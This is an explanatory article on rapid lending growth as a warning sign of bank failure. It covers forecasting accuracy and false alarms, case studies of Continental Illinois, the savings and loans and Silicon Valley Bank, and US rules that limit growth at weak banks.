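Growth gave a much longer warning before the 2008 financial crisis. *Bank Failures and the Source of Strength Doctrine* (Bouvatier, Brei and Yang, 2014) studied about 14,000 US commercial banks between 1995 and 2010, of which 313 failed from 2008 to 2010. From 2001 to 2007, lending grew by an average of 36.9% a year at the banks that later failed, compared with 13.9% at other banks.

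In the same study, rapid lending growth appeared earlier than the other warning signs. Five years or more before failure, the banks were already increasing their lending by 38% a year, though by the time they failed it was shrinking by 12% a year. Their profits and capital fell, and their bad loans rose, only in the last one or two years. Capital still averaged 10% of assets two years before failure and then fell to 2%, so a supervisor who watched only capital ratios would have had at most two years' notice.

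This is strong evidence that growth is a leading indicator of failure, but it comes from a single crisis. The figures are also averages, so a few banks with extreme growth could account for much of the gap. The failures were concentrated in a few states, with 55 in Georgia and 40 each in Florida and Illinois. Some of the difference in growth probably reflects local booms in which many banks grew quickly, including some that survived.

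### What growth adds to a good forecast

Correia and colleagues added different kinds of information to their model one at a time to see how much each improved the forecast. The table shows the AUC for predicting failure within a year. They measured solvency by a bank's profits relative to its assets in the modern sample, and by its accumulated profits relative to its capital in the older one.

| Information in the model | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
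|---|---|---|
| Solvency only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Noncore funding only | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Solvency and noncore funding together | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus bank growth and economic conditions | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Adding growth and economic conditions as predictors leaves the AUC in the modern sample at about 0.95. The result was the same when each year's failures were predicted using only data from earlier years, as a real forecaster would have to do. In the older sample, the AUC rises from 0.82 to 0.86. Fast growth predicted almost nothing before 1935, so the improvement must come mostly from shrinking banks and the state of the economy.

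Modern supervisors still have reason to watch growth, because this comparison covers only failures within one year, and fast growth carries no extra risk over that period. For failures within five years, the full model has an AUC of 0.83, but the paper does not report the AUC without growth. Its best evidence that growth helps predict failure over longer periods remains the extra 0.80 points of risk.

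An AUC of 0.95 also overstates how useful the model is as an early warning. Closing a bank is now largely a supervisor's decision, and supervisors often hesitate. Correia and colleagues point out that these delays make failures easier to predict, because visibly troubled banks stay open longer. Part of the model's success may therefore come from recognizing banks that could no longer be saved.

The model predicted bank failures less accurately in calmer times. Its AUC was 0.85 for 1959 to 1981 and 0.86 for 1994 to 2006, compared with 0.97 from 2007 onwards. Much of the lending that ruined banks after 2008 took place between 1994 and 2006, when an early warning would have been most valuable.

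The solvency measure can also miss losses from rising interest rates, because reported profits may not show them. The bank consultants Brian Graham and Bert Ely raised this objection in American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*. Emil Verner, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point. He said bad loans seem to matter more than interest rates in the typical failure, though rates certainly matter in some episodes, including the failures of 2023.

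### How many alarms would be false

With the full modern model, a supervisor could catch 92% of the banks that will fail in the coming year while wrongly flagging 10% of those that will survive. But only 0.34% of banks fail in an average year, so most of the alarms would be false.

Out of 10,000 banks, 34 would fail, and the supervisor would catch 31 of them. Another 9,966 would survive, and about 997 of those would be flagged by mistake. So of the 1,028 flagged banks, 31 would fail, or about 3 in 100. The general formula is

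share of flagged banks that fail = (0.92 × 0.0034) ÷ (0.92 × 0.0034 + 0.10 × 0.9966) ≈ 0.03.

The next table repeats the sum with stricter cut-offs that Correia and colleagues report.

| Predicted one-year risk needed to flag a bank | Failures caught, out of 34 | False alarms | Share of flagged banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1% and 1.5% | 31 | 997 | 3% |
| 2% | 30 | 548 | 5% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
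| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

With the strictest cut-off, 30% of the flagged banks fail within the year, but the supervisor misses half of all failures. The loosest cut-off may be good enough for choosing whose loan files to read, because the banks it flags are still about nine times as likely to fail as the average bank. But if the supervisor ordered flagged banks to stop lending, the order would affect more than two sound banks for every failing one, even with the strictest cut-off.

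These figures somewhat overstate false alarms, since a one-year test counts a bank that fails after 18 months as one. They are also averages over more than sixty years, and the chance that an alarm is followed by failure varies by period. For banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and funding, Liberty Street Economics puts the chance of failure within three years at about 14% between 1865 and 1904, 42% in the Great Depression and 26% in the modern period.

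### Flagging banks for growth alone

All those alarms use profits and funding as well as growth. A rule based only on growth would do much worse, and the five-year estimates give a rough idea of how much. If the five growth groups are equal in size and otherwise alike, an average failure rate of 1.5% implies that about 2.0% of the fastest growers fail within five years, compared with 1.8% of the slowest and 1.2% of the middle group.

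Out of 10,000 banks, 150 would fail over the five years. A supervisor who flagged the 2,000 fastest growers would catch about 40 of the 150 failures, and about 1,960 of the flagged banks would still be open. Flagging 2,000 banks at random would catch about 30.

Real banks that grow fast also tend to have riskier funding, so a growth rule would probably catch a few more failures than this. Flagging only the most extreme growers might also help, since the fastest-growing fifth of banks includes many with fairly ordinary growth. Even with these changes, growth alone seems unlikely to predict failure reliably.

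A supervisor can use growth to decide whose new loans to examine first, years before profits or capital show any damage. But the supervisor can't tell from growth alone which of the fast growers will fail, or when. Slow growth doesn't mean a bank is safe, because the bank may have grown fast earlier and now be closer to failure.

### When a whole economy is booming

Rapid lending growth can be a warning sign across a whole country as well as at a single bank. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) collected data for 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that growth in total credit is a powerful predictor of financial crises. Other economists, including Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong, have linked rapid credit growth to later losses at banks.

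According to Correia and colleagues, forecasts of financial crises from the growth of credit and asset prices typically have an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors. The economist Robin Greenwood, who studied data from 42 countries for 1950 to 2016, told Harvard Magazine that credit growth on its own has only modest forecasting ability: "You miss an enormous number of crises, and predict crises that never materialized."

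Some false alarms are booms with good causes. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel write that banking crises typically follow credit booms, but that many booms do not end in crisis, and some are a reasonable response to better economic prospects. Keeton's distinction between looser lending and stronger demand applies to countries as well as to banks. Greenwood and colleagues nevertheless concluded that crises are predictable enough to justify policies that restrain credit booms. Such policies can be justified despite many false alarms if a crisis costs far more than a period of slower lending.

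The figures of 0.95 for individual banks and 0.65 to 0.75 for countries are based on different information. The bank forecasts draw mostly on profits and funding in the last year before failure, when much of the damage is already visible, while the country forecasts rely on growth in credit and prices. The gap therefore doesn't show that banks are easier to predict than countries, and the lower figures may be a better guide to how well growth predicts trouble by itself.

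Individual banks' accounts can also help predict waves of failures. Correia and colleagues averaged their forecasts for all banks in each year, using only data from earlier years, and compared the average with the failure rate that followed. The forecasts accounted for 40% of the variation in the failure rate over the whole period and 81% since 1970. They were too low in the worst years of the Great Depression, when some bank failures may have caused others.

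A supervisor who only ranks banks by growth will miss a general boom. If every bank in the country doubles its lending in three years, a fifth of them will still count as the slowest growers, just as in a quiet year. The supervisor has to compare total lending with past levels or with the size of the economy to notice the boom.

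## Growth at Continental Illinois, the savings and loans and Silicon Valley Bank

Continental Illinois, hundreds of US savings and loans, and Silicon Valley Bank all grew very fast before they collapsed, and officials later reviewed each collapse in detail. Continental grew by lending to businesses, which fits the research on loan losses. The savings and loans grew while many of them were already insolvent, and Silicon Valley Bank grew mostly by buying government-backed bonds. Because these cases all ended badly, we also need fast growers that survived in order to count false alarms.

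### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was a conservative Chicago bank until the mid-1970s, when its managers set out to make it one of the country's largest business lenders, and by 1981 it was the largest. The figures in the table come from the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter in its history of the 1980s banking crises.

| End of year | Total assets | Loans | Loan growth in the year | Loss provisions as a share of loans | Capital ratio |
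|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | $25.0bn | $14.5bn | | 0.36% | 4.4% |
| 1978 | $29.9bn | $17.5bn | 21% | 0.33% | 4.1% |
| 1979 | $34.3bn | $21.9bn | 25% | 0.30% | 4.0% |
| 1980 | $40.3bn | $25.7bn | 18% | 0.35% | 3.8% |
| 1981 | $45.2bn | $31.1bn | 21% | 0.37% | 3.9% |
| 1982 | $41.3bn | $32.2bn | 4% | 1.48% | 4.3% |
| 1983 | $40.7bn | $30.1bn | −6% | 1.19% | 4.5% |

Loans made up more than four-fifths of Continental Illinois's asset growth between 1977 and 1981. Its lending to US businesses nearly tripled, from $5.1 billion in 1976 to $14.3 billion in 1981. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* puts this rapid growth at the core of the bank's crisis and describes how aggressively the bank competed for oil and gas loans.

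Some of Continental's worst loans came from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that made speculative loans for oil and gas exploration and sold them to larger banks. Continental bought $1 billion of them, more than twice the assets Penn Square kept on its own books and more than half of Continental's capital. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and many of the loans it had sold turned out to be nearly worthless.

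Until then, Continental had looked like the fast-growing banks that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, with good profits and low provisions for loan losses. Its average return on equity (profit divided by capital) from 1977 to 1981 was the second highest among the ten largest US banks. Its provisions quadrupled in 1982, as its growth stopped.

One earlier clue in the accounts was that the return on assets slipped slightly while loans rose from 58% of assets to 69%. That shift should have raised profits, since loans usually earn more than other assets. The FDIC infers that the newer loans carried lower interest rates, and that Continental may have been charging less than the market rate. A Chicago competitor complained in 1981 that Continental was making fixed-rate loans at 16% when the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, was 20%.

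Illinois law largely confined Continental to its main office, so it had few household depositors. Core deposits, the stable kind, funded 22% of its assets in 1977 and 13% in 1981. Most of its other funding came from large deposits and short-term borrowing, much of it from abroad. After Penn Square failed, US investors demanded higher rates and Continental relied even more on foreign money. By early 1984 it had $2.3 billion of non-performing loans, more than its capital. In May, overseas depositors began a run.

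To rescue the bank, the FDIC promised to protect every depositor, bought $4.5 billion of bad loans and took an 80% stake, at a final cost of about $1.1 billion. Regulators never closed Continental, so it does not meet Correia and colleagues' definition of failure.

Continental's supervisors had seen the growth. C. T. Conover, who headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told Congress that the OCC had considered whether it should have stopped the growth strategy as early as 1976. He thought that would have been inappropriate, but a 1985 congressional staff report criticized the OCC for taking no decisive action before 1983 to slow the growth or raise the capital ratio, and for not making Continental fix known problems in how it managed its loans. The OCC's examiners had also relied too much on the bank's own controls, which were poor, when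 they sampled loans.

Charles Partee, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a more practical reason for the delay. He said that when banks are expanding quickly and can show good profits, trying to hold them back is "just not going to be acceptable." The OCC did not get Continental to sign a formal agreement until 1983. The bank then planned to shrink and lend more cautiously, but it already had the bad loans.

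A supervisor watching growth could have acted much sooner. Continental's assets grew by 60% in the three years to the end of 1979, more than four years before the run. By the end of 1983, five months before the run, three-year growth was only 1%. The capital ratio was even less help, because it was then at its highest in seven years.

### The savings and loans

Savings and loans took in household savings and lent the money out as long, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, these institutions had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. Figures in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, another chapter of the FDIC's history, show that many became insolvent before they began to grow quickly. In these figures, an institution is insolvent if its debts exceeded its assets, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets.

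| End of year | Total assets of savings and loans | Growth in the year | Number insolvent | Share of assets held by insolvent institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $604bn | | 43 | 0.1% |
| 1981 | $640bn | 6% | 112 | 4% |
| 1982 | $686bn | 7% | 415 | 32% |
| 1983 | $814bn | 19% | 515 | 35% |
| 1984 | $976bn | 20% | 695 | 37% |
| 1985 | $1,068bn | 9% | 705 | 34% |
| 1986 | $1,162bn | 9% | 672 | 30% |
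| 1987 | $1,249bn | 7% | 672 | 28% |
| 1988 | $1,349bn | 8% | 508 | 22% |

So for the industry as a whole, capital was the earlier warning sign. But the federal fund that insured these deposits had only $6.3 billion at the end of 1982, and closing the insolvent institutions would have cost about $25 billion. The government instead lowered capital requirements and let savings and loans make riskier investments, hoping they would recover when interest rates fell.

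The owners of insolvent savings and loans had a strong reason to grow. With no capital left to lose, they would keep the profits if a gamble succeeded, while the insurance fund would bear the losses if it failed. Insured savers had little reason to care which bank held their money, so an insolvent lender could attract deposits by offering higher interest rates.

The fastest-growing savings and loans depended most on funding that tends to be withdrawn quickly. In June 1984, ordinary household deposits made up more than 80% of liabilities at those growing by less than 15% a year, but only 59% at those growing by more than 50%. The fast growers also put more of their money into commercial property and land.

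Property loans could look healthy for years. In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks to borrow $1 million for two years. The lender adds $240,000 of interest and a $40,000 fee to the loan and pays itself both out of the $1.28 million, so the developer cannot miss a payment in those two years. The lender reports a profit although it has received no outside money. Fees like this accounted for nearly all profits at the fastest-growing lenders in 1983 and 1984.

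Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. By then, large certificates of deposit made up more than 90% of its liabilities. Supervisors could have had perhaps two years' warning from its growth at most, far less than they had at Continental. They had longer to act on the growth of the savings and loan industry as a whole, which sped up in 1983, five years before the annual cost of failures peaked at $47 billion.

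### The 1985 growth rule

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the savings and loans, allowed them to grow fast with little capital. It let each institution calculate its required capital from its average size over five years, and gave newer institutions twenty years to reach the full requirement. One lender with more than $119 million of liabilities had grown by over 950% in less than two years, and needed only $91,000 of capital. A new institution with $2 million of capital could grow to $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.

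In January 1985 the Board adopted a rule to change this, which it published in the Federal Register (1985). It phased out most of the averaging and made the capital required for new liabilities depend on how fast they grew:

| Annual growth in liabilities | Capital required for the new liabilities |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 3% |
| Between 15% and 25% | One-fifth of the growth rate, so 4% at 20% growth |
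| Above 25% | 5% |

Suppose a savings and loan has $200 million of liabilities. If they grow by $20 million (10%) in a year, it needs up to $0.6 million more capital. If they grow by $60 million (30%), it needs $3 million more.

The rule also required an institution with more than $100 million of assets to get approval before its liabilities grew at an annual rate above 25% for two quarters in a row. The institution had to submit a plan, and an official would judge whether its managers could handle the larger size, how stable the funding was and what risks the new investments carried. Once the plan was complete, the official had 30 days to object.

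According to the FDIC, institutions short of capital faced a tighter growth limit and could grow only by the interest they credited to existing deposits.

The Board received 313 public comments on its draft; 139 opposed it and 15 endorsed it. Alan Greenspan, then a private economist, argued that savings and loans had to grow to fix their basic problem, because new loans at current rates would dilute the old mortgages. The Board replied that this could work for one lender but not for all of them at once. Higher deposit rates mostly move savings from one institution to another, so if all lenders tried to grow, they would bid up the cost of deposits and have more reason to take risks.

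Others wanted closer supervision instead of a general rule. The Board replied that some institutions were growing by 50% to more than 100% a year, and that the damage would be done before an examiner arrived. Examiners also had to rely on quarterly reports, which often left out losses.

In testimony to Congress, the FDIC supported the rule linking required capital to growth, although it thought the required capital was still much too low (FDIC, 1985). It rejected the claim that the rule interfered with free competition, because deposit insurance was almost the only reason undercapitalized lenders could attract money.

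Some institutions tried to get around the rule before it took effect. The Board planned to measure growth in 1985 from the level of liabilities at the end of 1984, so these institutions borrowed more in December, intending to shed the extra later and appear to shrink. The Board found out and adjusted the starting point. It also let its officials disregard transactions designed to evade the rule.

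Growth in total assets slowed from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985, and the FDIC credits the growth restrictions. The timing is consistent with this, but the Board also restricted risky investments on the same day, so it is hard to know how much each measure contributed.

Slower growth did not reduce the number of insolvent institutions, which was 695 at the end of 1984 and 705 a year later. The Board still lacked the money to close them and could not undo the loans they had already made. The insolvent institutions kept paying high rates to hold on to their deposits, which raised costs for healthy competitors too. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, more than six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent institutions in early 1983.

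### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, who raised large sums during the pandemic and deposited much of the money there. Its annual accounts show total assets of about $71 billion at the end of 2019, $116 billion a year later and $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank grew by more than 60% in 2020 and more than 80% in 2021, then barely grew in 2022.

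Silicon Valley Bank's loans grew more slowly than its total assets, from about $33 billion to $45 billion and then $66 billion, and made up less than a quarter of the new assets. The bank put most of the rest into long-term government-backed bonds. Nearly all the money came from deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, so depositors had a strong reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and start-ups began drawing down their deposits. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank.

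Silicon Valley Bank's lending doubled in two years, which is fast, so loan growth would have given some warning but understated the danger. A supervisor who took that growth as a sign of bad lending would have examined the loan files, when the losses were in the bonds. The finding that growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns would have been wrongly reassuring in this case.

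Supervisors also had less warning at Silicon Valley Bank than at Continental. They could see the growth in total assets at the end of 2020, about 26 months before the bank failed. By the end of 2021, when it had tripled in size, the failure was only 14 months away.

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank that April and found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew larger and more complex. When they did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reports that Michael Barr, who led the review, pointed out that the bank had tripled in size in two years while supervisors kept calling its governance satisfactory.

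According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they had repeatedly noticed weak risk management. Over the same period they rated its liquidity strong, based on limited reviews designed for smaller firms. A bank that triples in size in two years can easily outgrow the kind of examination it receives. A rule tying reviews to growth could have prompted a full liquidity review before the bank's official classification caught up with its size.

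Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Supervisors already had plenty of evidence of trouble, and another warning might not have led to action either. In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess forward-looking risks alongside financial indicators.

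Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory capital gave no warning of its failure. At the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed, the bank was well capitalized, the highest category under prompt corrective action. The rules let it exclude unrealized losses on its bonds from the capital figures that determined its category.

### Which measures would have worked, and the false alarms

The FDIC compares Continental's growth from 1976 to 1981 with that of the other nine largest US banks, none of which failed in the 1980s. Readers can use this comparison to count the false alarms that different growth cut-offs would have produced.

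| Five-year growth needed to flag a bank | Flagged on US business lending | Flagged on total assets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Continental and 4 others | Continental and 3 others |
| 100% | Continental and 3 others | Continental only |
| 150% | Continental only | None |

Both measures could have picked out Continental without false alarms, but only with a cut-off chosen in hindsight. At the end of 1981, nobody had a reason to prefer a cut-off of 150% to one of 100% for business lending. Total assets did at least as well as lending in this small group, even though bad loans ruined the bank.

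Chemical Bank in New York is the most useful comparison. No other large bank grew as fast as Continental, but Chemical came close, with business lending up 133% in five years against Continental's 180%. Its average capital ratio was also slightly lower than Continental's. Yet Chemical was healthy enough in early 1984 to buy Continental's credit card business for $157 million, and it later took over Manufacturers Hanover and Chase Manhattan. An order to stop lending in 1981 would have held back a bank that turned out to be sound.

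There would have been many more false alarms among savings and loans. The 1985 rule withdrew the favourable five-year averaging from institutions growing faster than 10% a year, or 15% for those with $100 million of assets or less. According to figures in the Federal Register, 1,318 of about 3,130 institutions exceeded these limits in the third quarter of 1984. Between 1985 and 1988, 368 savings and loans failed, and another 508 were insolvent but still open at the end of 1988. Even if all 876 had been among the 1,318, a third of the alarms would have been false. The real share was probably higher, since some slow-growing lenders had also become insolvent when interest rates rose.

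The 25% line for prior approval would have flagged fewer institutions, though the Board did not say how many. The same line would have missed Continental, whose liabilities never grew by more than about 20% in a year during its boom. Empire would have been exempt until its assets passed $100 million, which, if it grew at a steady rate, happened only about a year before it failed. Silicon Valley Bank would have crossed the line in 2020, more than two years before it failed.

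For Silicon Valley Bank, the best measure was growth in total assets. It would also have produced false alarms, because deposits rose sharply at banks across the country during the pandemic, and most of those banks survived. Comparing each bank's growth with that of its peers would have removed many of these alarms. The supervisor would still have had to check what the bank was buying with the new money.

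Supervisors could narrow the list further by looking at funding, since all of these lenders relied on funding they could lose quickly. But the usual measure of noncore funding would have worked better for Continental and Empire than for Silicon Valley Bank, which was funded mostly by ordinary business accounts that paid little or no interest. A supervisor would have had to look at the share of deposits above the insurance limit to see the danger there.

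## Growth limits as a remedy for weak banks

A profitable bank that is expanding quickly will resist attempts to slow it down, as the regulators of Continental Illinois found. Limiting growth is easier to justify once a bank has run short of capital. Since 1992, prompt corrective action rules have required weak US banks to stop growing, even without an order from a regulator.

### Five categories of capital

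Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories based on several capital ratios. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets, much like the example bank's capital ratio. The other main ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. A loan in the 50% class, for example, counts for half its value.

Capital also comes in three grades. Common equity tier 1, the strictest, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds limited amounts of long-term debt and loan-loss reserves. The table shows the levels in the FDIC's enforcement manual.

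| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1, risk-based | Common equity tier 1, risk-based | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
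| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity (roughly, tier 1 capital) of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

A bank must meet every ratio in the row to belong to either of the top two categories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example in *Bank Regulation* (2011) of a fast-growing bank with total capital of 9% and tier 1 capital of 6%. Both are high enough, but its leverage ratio is only 3.5%, so the bank is undercapitalized.

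The categories are close together. The example bank, with 6 of capital and 100 of assets, leaves the top category by leverage ratio after losing slightly more than 1. Each further loss of about 1 moves it down another category, and it becomes critically undercapitalized after losing just over 4 in total.

In 2026 regulators made it easier for small banks to stay in the top category. A bank with less than $10 billion of assets can choose to report only a leverage ratio, and it counts as well capitalized if that ratio meets a minimum. Congress requires regulators to set the minimum between 8% and 10%, as the OCC (2026) explains, and they cut it from 9% to 8%. They also gave banks that temporarily fall out of compliance four quarters to recover instead of two, according to the FDIC. Both changes took effect on July 1, but they do not affect the growth rule, which applies to banks with far less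 capital.

### What each category sets off

A well capitalized bank faces almost no restrictions under the scheme, though no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An adequately capitalized bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits. That restriction comes from a related law, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a report by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve.

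The main restrictions begin when a bank becomes undercapitalized. It must stop paying dividends and, usually within 45 days, submit a plan to restore its capital. The plan must state how much capital the bank will have each year and what kinds of business it will do. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, a regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, and is liable for up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally cannot grow, buy other companies, open branches or enter new lines of business.

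If a bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, or fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one further step from a list. The law favors making the bank sell shares or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliated companies, and capping the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can also dismiss directors, tighten the growth limit or order the bank to shrink.

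Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator normally has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell it or wind it up. The regulator can choose another course if the FDIC agrees, but only for a limited time unless officials certify that the bank is viable. Regulators kept closely to this timetable in the years around the 2008 crisis. The inspectors general found that 117 banks became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, and that regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129.

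### How the growth rule works

An undercapitalized bank, in the words of the U.S. Code, "shall not permit its average total assets during any calendar quarter to exceed" the previous quarter's average unless it meets three conditions:

- The regulator has accepted the bank's capital plan.
- The growth is consistent with that plan.
- The bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough for the bank to become adequately capitalized within a reasonable time.

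The bank must meet all three, although the FDIC's manual summarizes them more loosely, with an "or" before the last.

The bank averages its total assets at the close of each business day in the quarter, so it can't comply by shrinking for a day when the quarter ends. The savings and loans that inflated their liabilities at the end of 1984 would have gained less under a daily average.

Suppose a bank has capital of 3.5 and average assets of 100, and adds 0.2 of profit to its capital each quarter. The table shows its capital ratio at three rates of growth.

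| Quarter | Capital | Ratio with no growth | Ratio if assets grow by 1 a quarter | Ratio if assets grow by 6 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.5 | 3.50% | 3.50% | 3.50% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.70% | 3.66% | 3.49% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.90% | 3.82% | 3.48% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.10% | 3.98% | 3.47% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.30% | 4.13% | 3.47% |

Without an accepted plan, the bank's assets must stay at 100 or below, and its ratio passes 4% in the third quarter. If an accepted plan allows it, the bank could probably grow by 1 a quarter, which would delay its return to 4% by one quarter. Growth of 6 a quarter would break the rule even though the bank is profitable and its capital is rising, because the ratio improves only if capital grows by a larger percentage than assets.

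The limit can also fall if the bank shrinks. If its average assets drop to 95 in one quarter, the limit for the next quarter is 95, unless the bank has an accepted plan that lets it grow back.

This rule limits a bank's growth when its capital is low, regardless of how fast the bank has grown in the past. A bank that has not grown for ten years must stay at its present size if bad loans use up its capital, and a bank with ample capital can double in a year without facing a limit under the scheme. Other rules, such as the 1985 rule for savings and loans, apply when an institution grows quickly.

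### Where the scheme came from

In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed a system later called structured early intervention and resolution. Regulators would announce several capital levels in advance, take stricter measures as a bank's capital fell below each one, and close the bank while it still had some capital. Shareholders, rather than the deposit insurer, would then bear the losses.

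Congress took up growth limits after a run of failures. Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loans closed or needed government help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Regulators had often known about the trouble. In a 1991 study of 72 troubled banks, the GAO concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases.

GAO proposed "tripwires", the earliest of which would be triggered by unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. The Treasury proposed dividing banks into zones according to their capital. The inspectors general recount that Congress adopted versions of both proposals in December 1991. One section of the law created prompt corrective action, and the next required regulators to set standards for matters such as lending, management and earnings.

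The second part became much weaker in 1994, when Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings and let regulators issue guidelines instead. Regulators other than the OCC rarely used it after that. Low capital became the only condition that required regulators to act, although GAO had warned that capital usually falls after other problems appear.

### Why stop growth early

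Growth without new capital can push a bank into a lower category. If the example bank grew from 100 of assets to 125, its 6 of capital would be 4.8% of assets, and it would drop out of the top category. If a bank with 3.5 of capital grew by the same amount, its ratio would fall from 3.5% to 2.8%, and it would become significantly undercapitalized. According to the inspectors general, GAO identified growth without a matching increase in capital in 1991 as one of the problems that led to capital shortages.

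A nearly insolvent bank also has a reason to gamble with insured money, as many savings and loans did. Suppose a bank with 1 of capital takes in 25 of new insured deposits to fund a project that is equally likely to gain 8 or lose 12. The project loses 2 on average. But if it succeeds, the owners have 9, and if it fails, they lose only their 1 and the insurer pays the other 11. The owners' stake rises from 1 to 4.5 on average, and the insurer can expect to lose 5.5. A bank with 15 of capital would turn the project down, because its owners would bear the whole loss and their stake would fall to 13 on average.

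A growth limit stops the weak bank from raising the 25 of new deposits, but the bank could still sell 25 of safe bonds and gamble with the proceeds, so a growth limit works better with controls on what the bank does. The law also restricts new lines of business and lets regulators ban activities that are too risky. The inspectors general judged that the scheme as a whole helped prevent seriously troubled banks from taking large risks to rebuild their capital.

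Stopping growth also limits what the deposit insurer could lose. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) report in *Supervising Failing Banks* that the FDIC loses an average of 23 cents for every dollar of assets at a failed bank. If new assets lose money at the same rate, a bank that grows from $100 million to $125 million in assets before it fails raises the FDIC's loss from $23 million to almost $29 million. The extra loss could be larger if the bank's last loans are also its riskiest.

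A growth limit is much easier to reverse than a forced merger or a closure, so it is a reasonable early step when regulators are still unsure whether a bank can recover. Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalized bank can start growing again once the regulator has accepted its plan to restore capital and its capital ratio is rising fast enough. The limit can still do lasting harm, because a business that the bank turns away may move its account elsewhere for good.

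### A late trigger

The 2008 crisis was the scheme's first serious test. GAO found that 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse from January 2006 to September 2010. By the end of that period, most were still in trouble or no longer existed.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
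| Open and no longer in either group | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the thresholds. The median loss to the insurance fund was 29.1% of assets for these banks and 27.7% for banks that went through the scheme. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the scheme reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With such a small comparison group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

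The inspectors general concluded that the scheme restricted asset growth and access to risky funding but did little to solve the banks' problems. Most banks reached the threshold too late. In a review of 120 failures, the median bank became undercapitalized only 107 days before it failed. A bank normally has 45 days to submit its plan and the regulator generally has 60 more to decide on it, so if both used the full time, the median bank would get its answer two days before it failed.

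Many banks did not pass through every category before failing. Of 108 failed banks that had gone through the scheme, 45 fell into only one of the three undercapitalized categories, and 20 of those 45 went straight from well or adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized. Of 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010, nearly all had capital well above the top threshold a year before failing.

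The banks' reported figures also overstated their remaining capital. When the FDIC valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median bank's assets were worth 36% less than its books showed. Raising the thresholds by a point or two would have made little difference with losses this large, since a loss of just over 4% is enough to take the example bank from the top category to the bottom.

A bank's reported capital depends partly on its examiners. Correia and colleagues found that the ratio of capital to assets at failing banks fell about 9 percentage points over their last five years. About 4 of those points came when banks corrected accounts they had submitted earlier, often after an examination. A regulator who doesn't check the loans may therefore leave a bank free to grow when its true capital is already below the threshold.

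These banks' lending was on average already shrinking by the time they failed, and a rule against growth makes little difference to a shrinking bank. Such a rule would have mattered more in the 1980s, when insolvent savings and loans kept expanding for years.

Regulators could have limited growth earlier by using their own ratings. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and in the same 120 failures they gave the median bank a 4 or 5 about 275 days before it failed. A growth limit tied to that rating would have begun roughly five months sooner. That would still have been long after the lending boom, and the ratings are less reliable further ahead of failure. Correia and colleagues found that in the five years before failure, more than half of the ratings given to failing banks were satisfactory or better.

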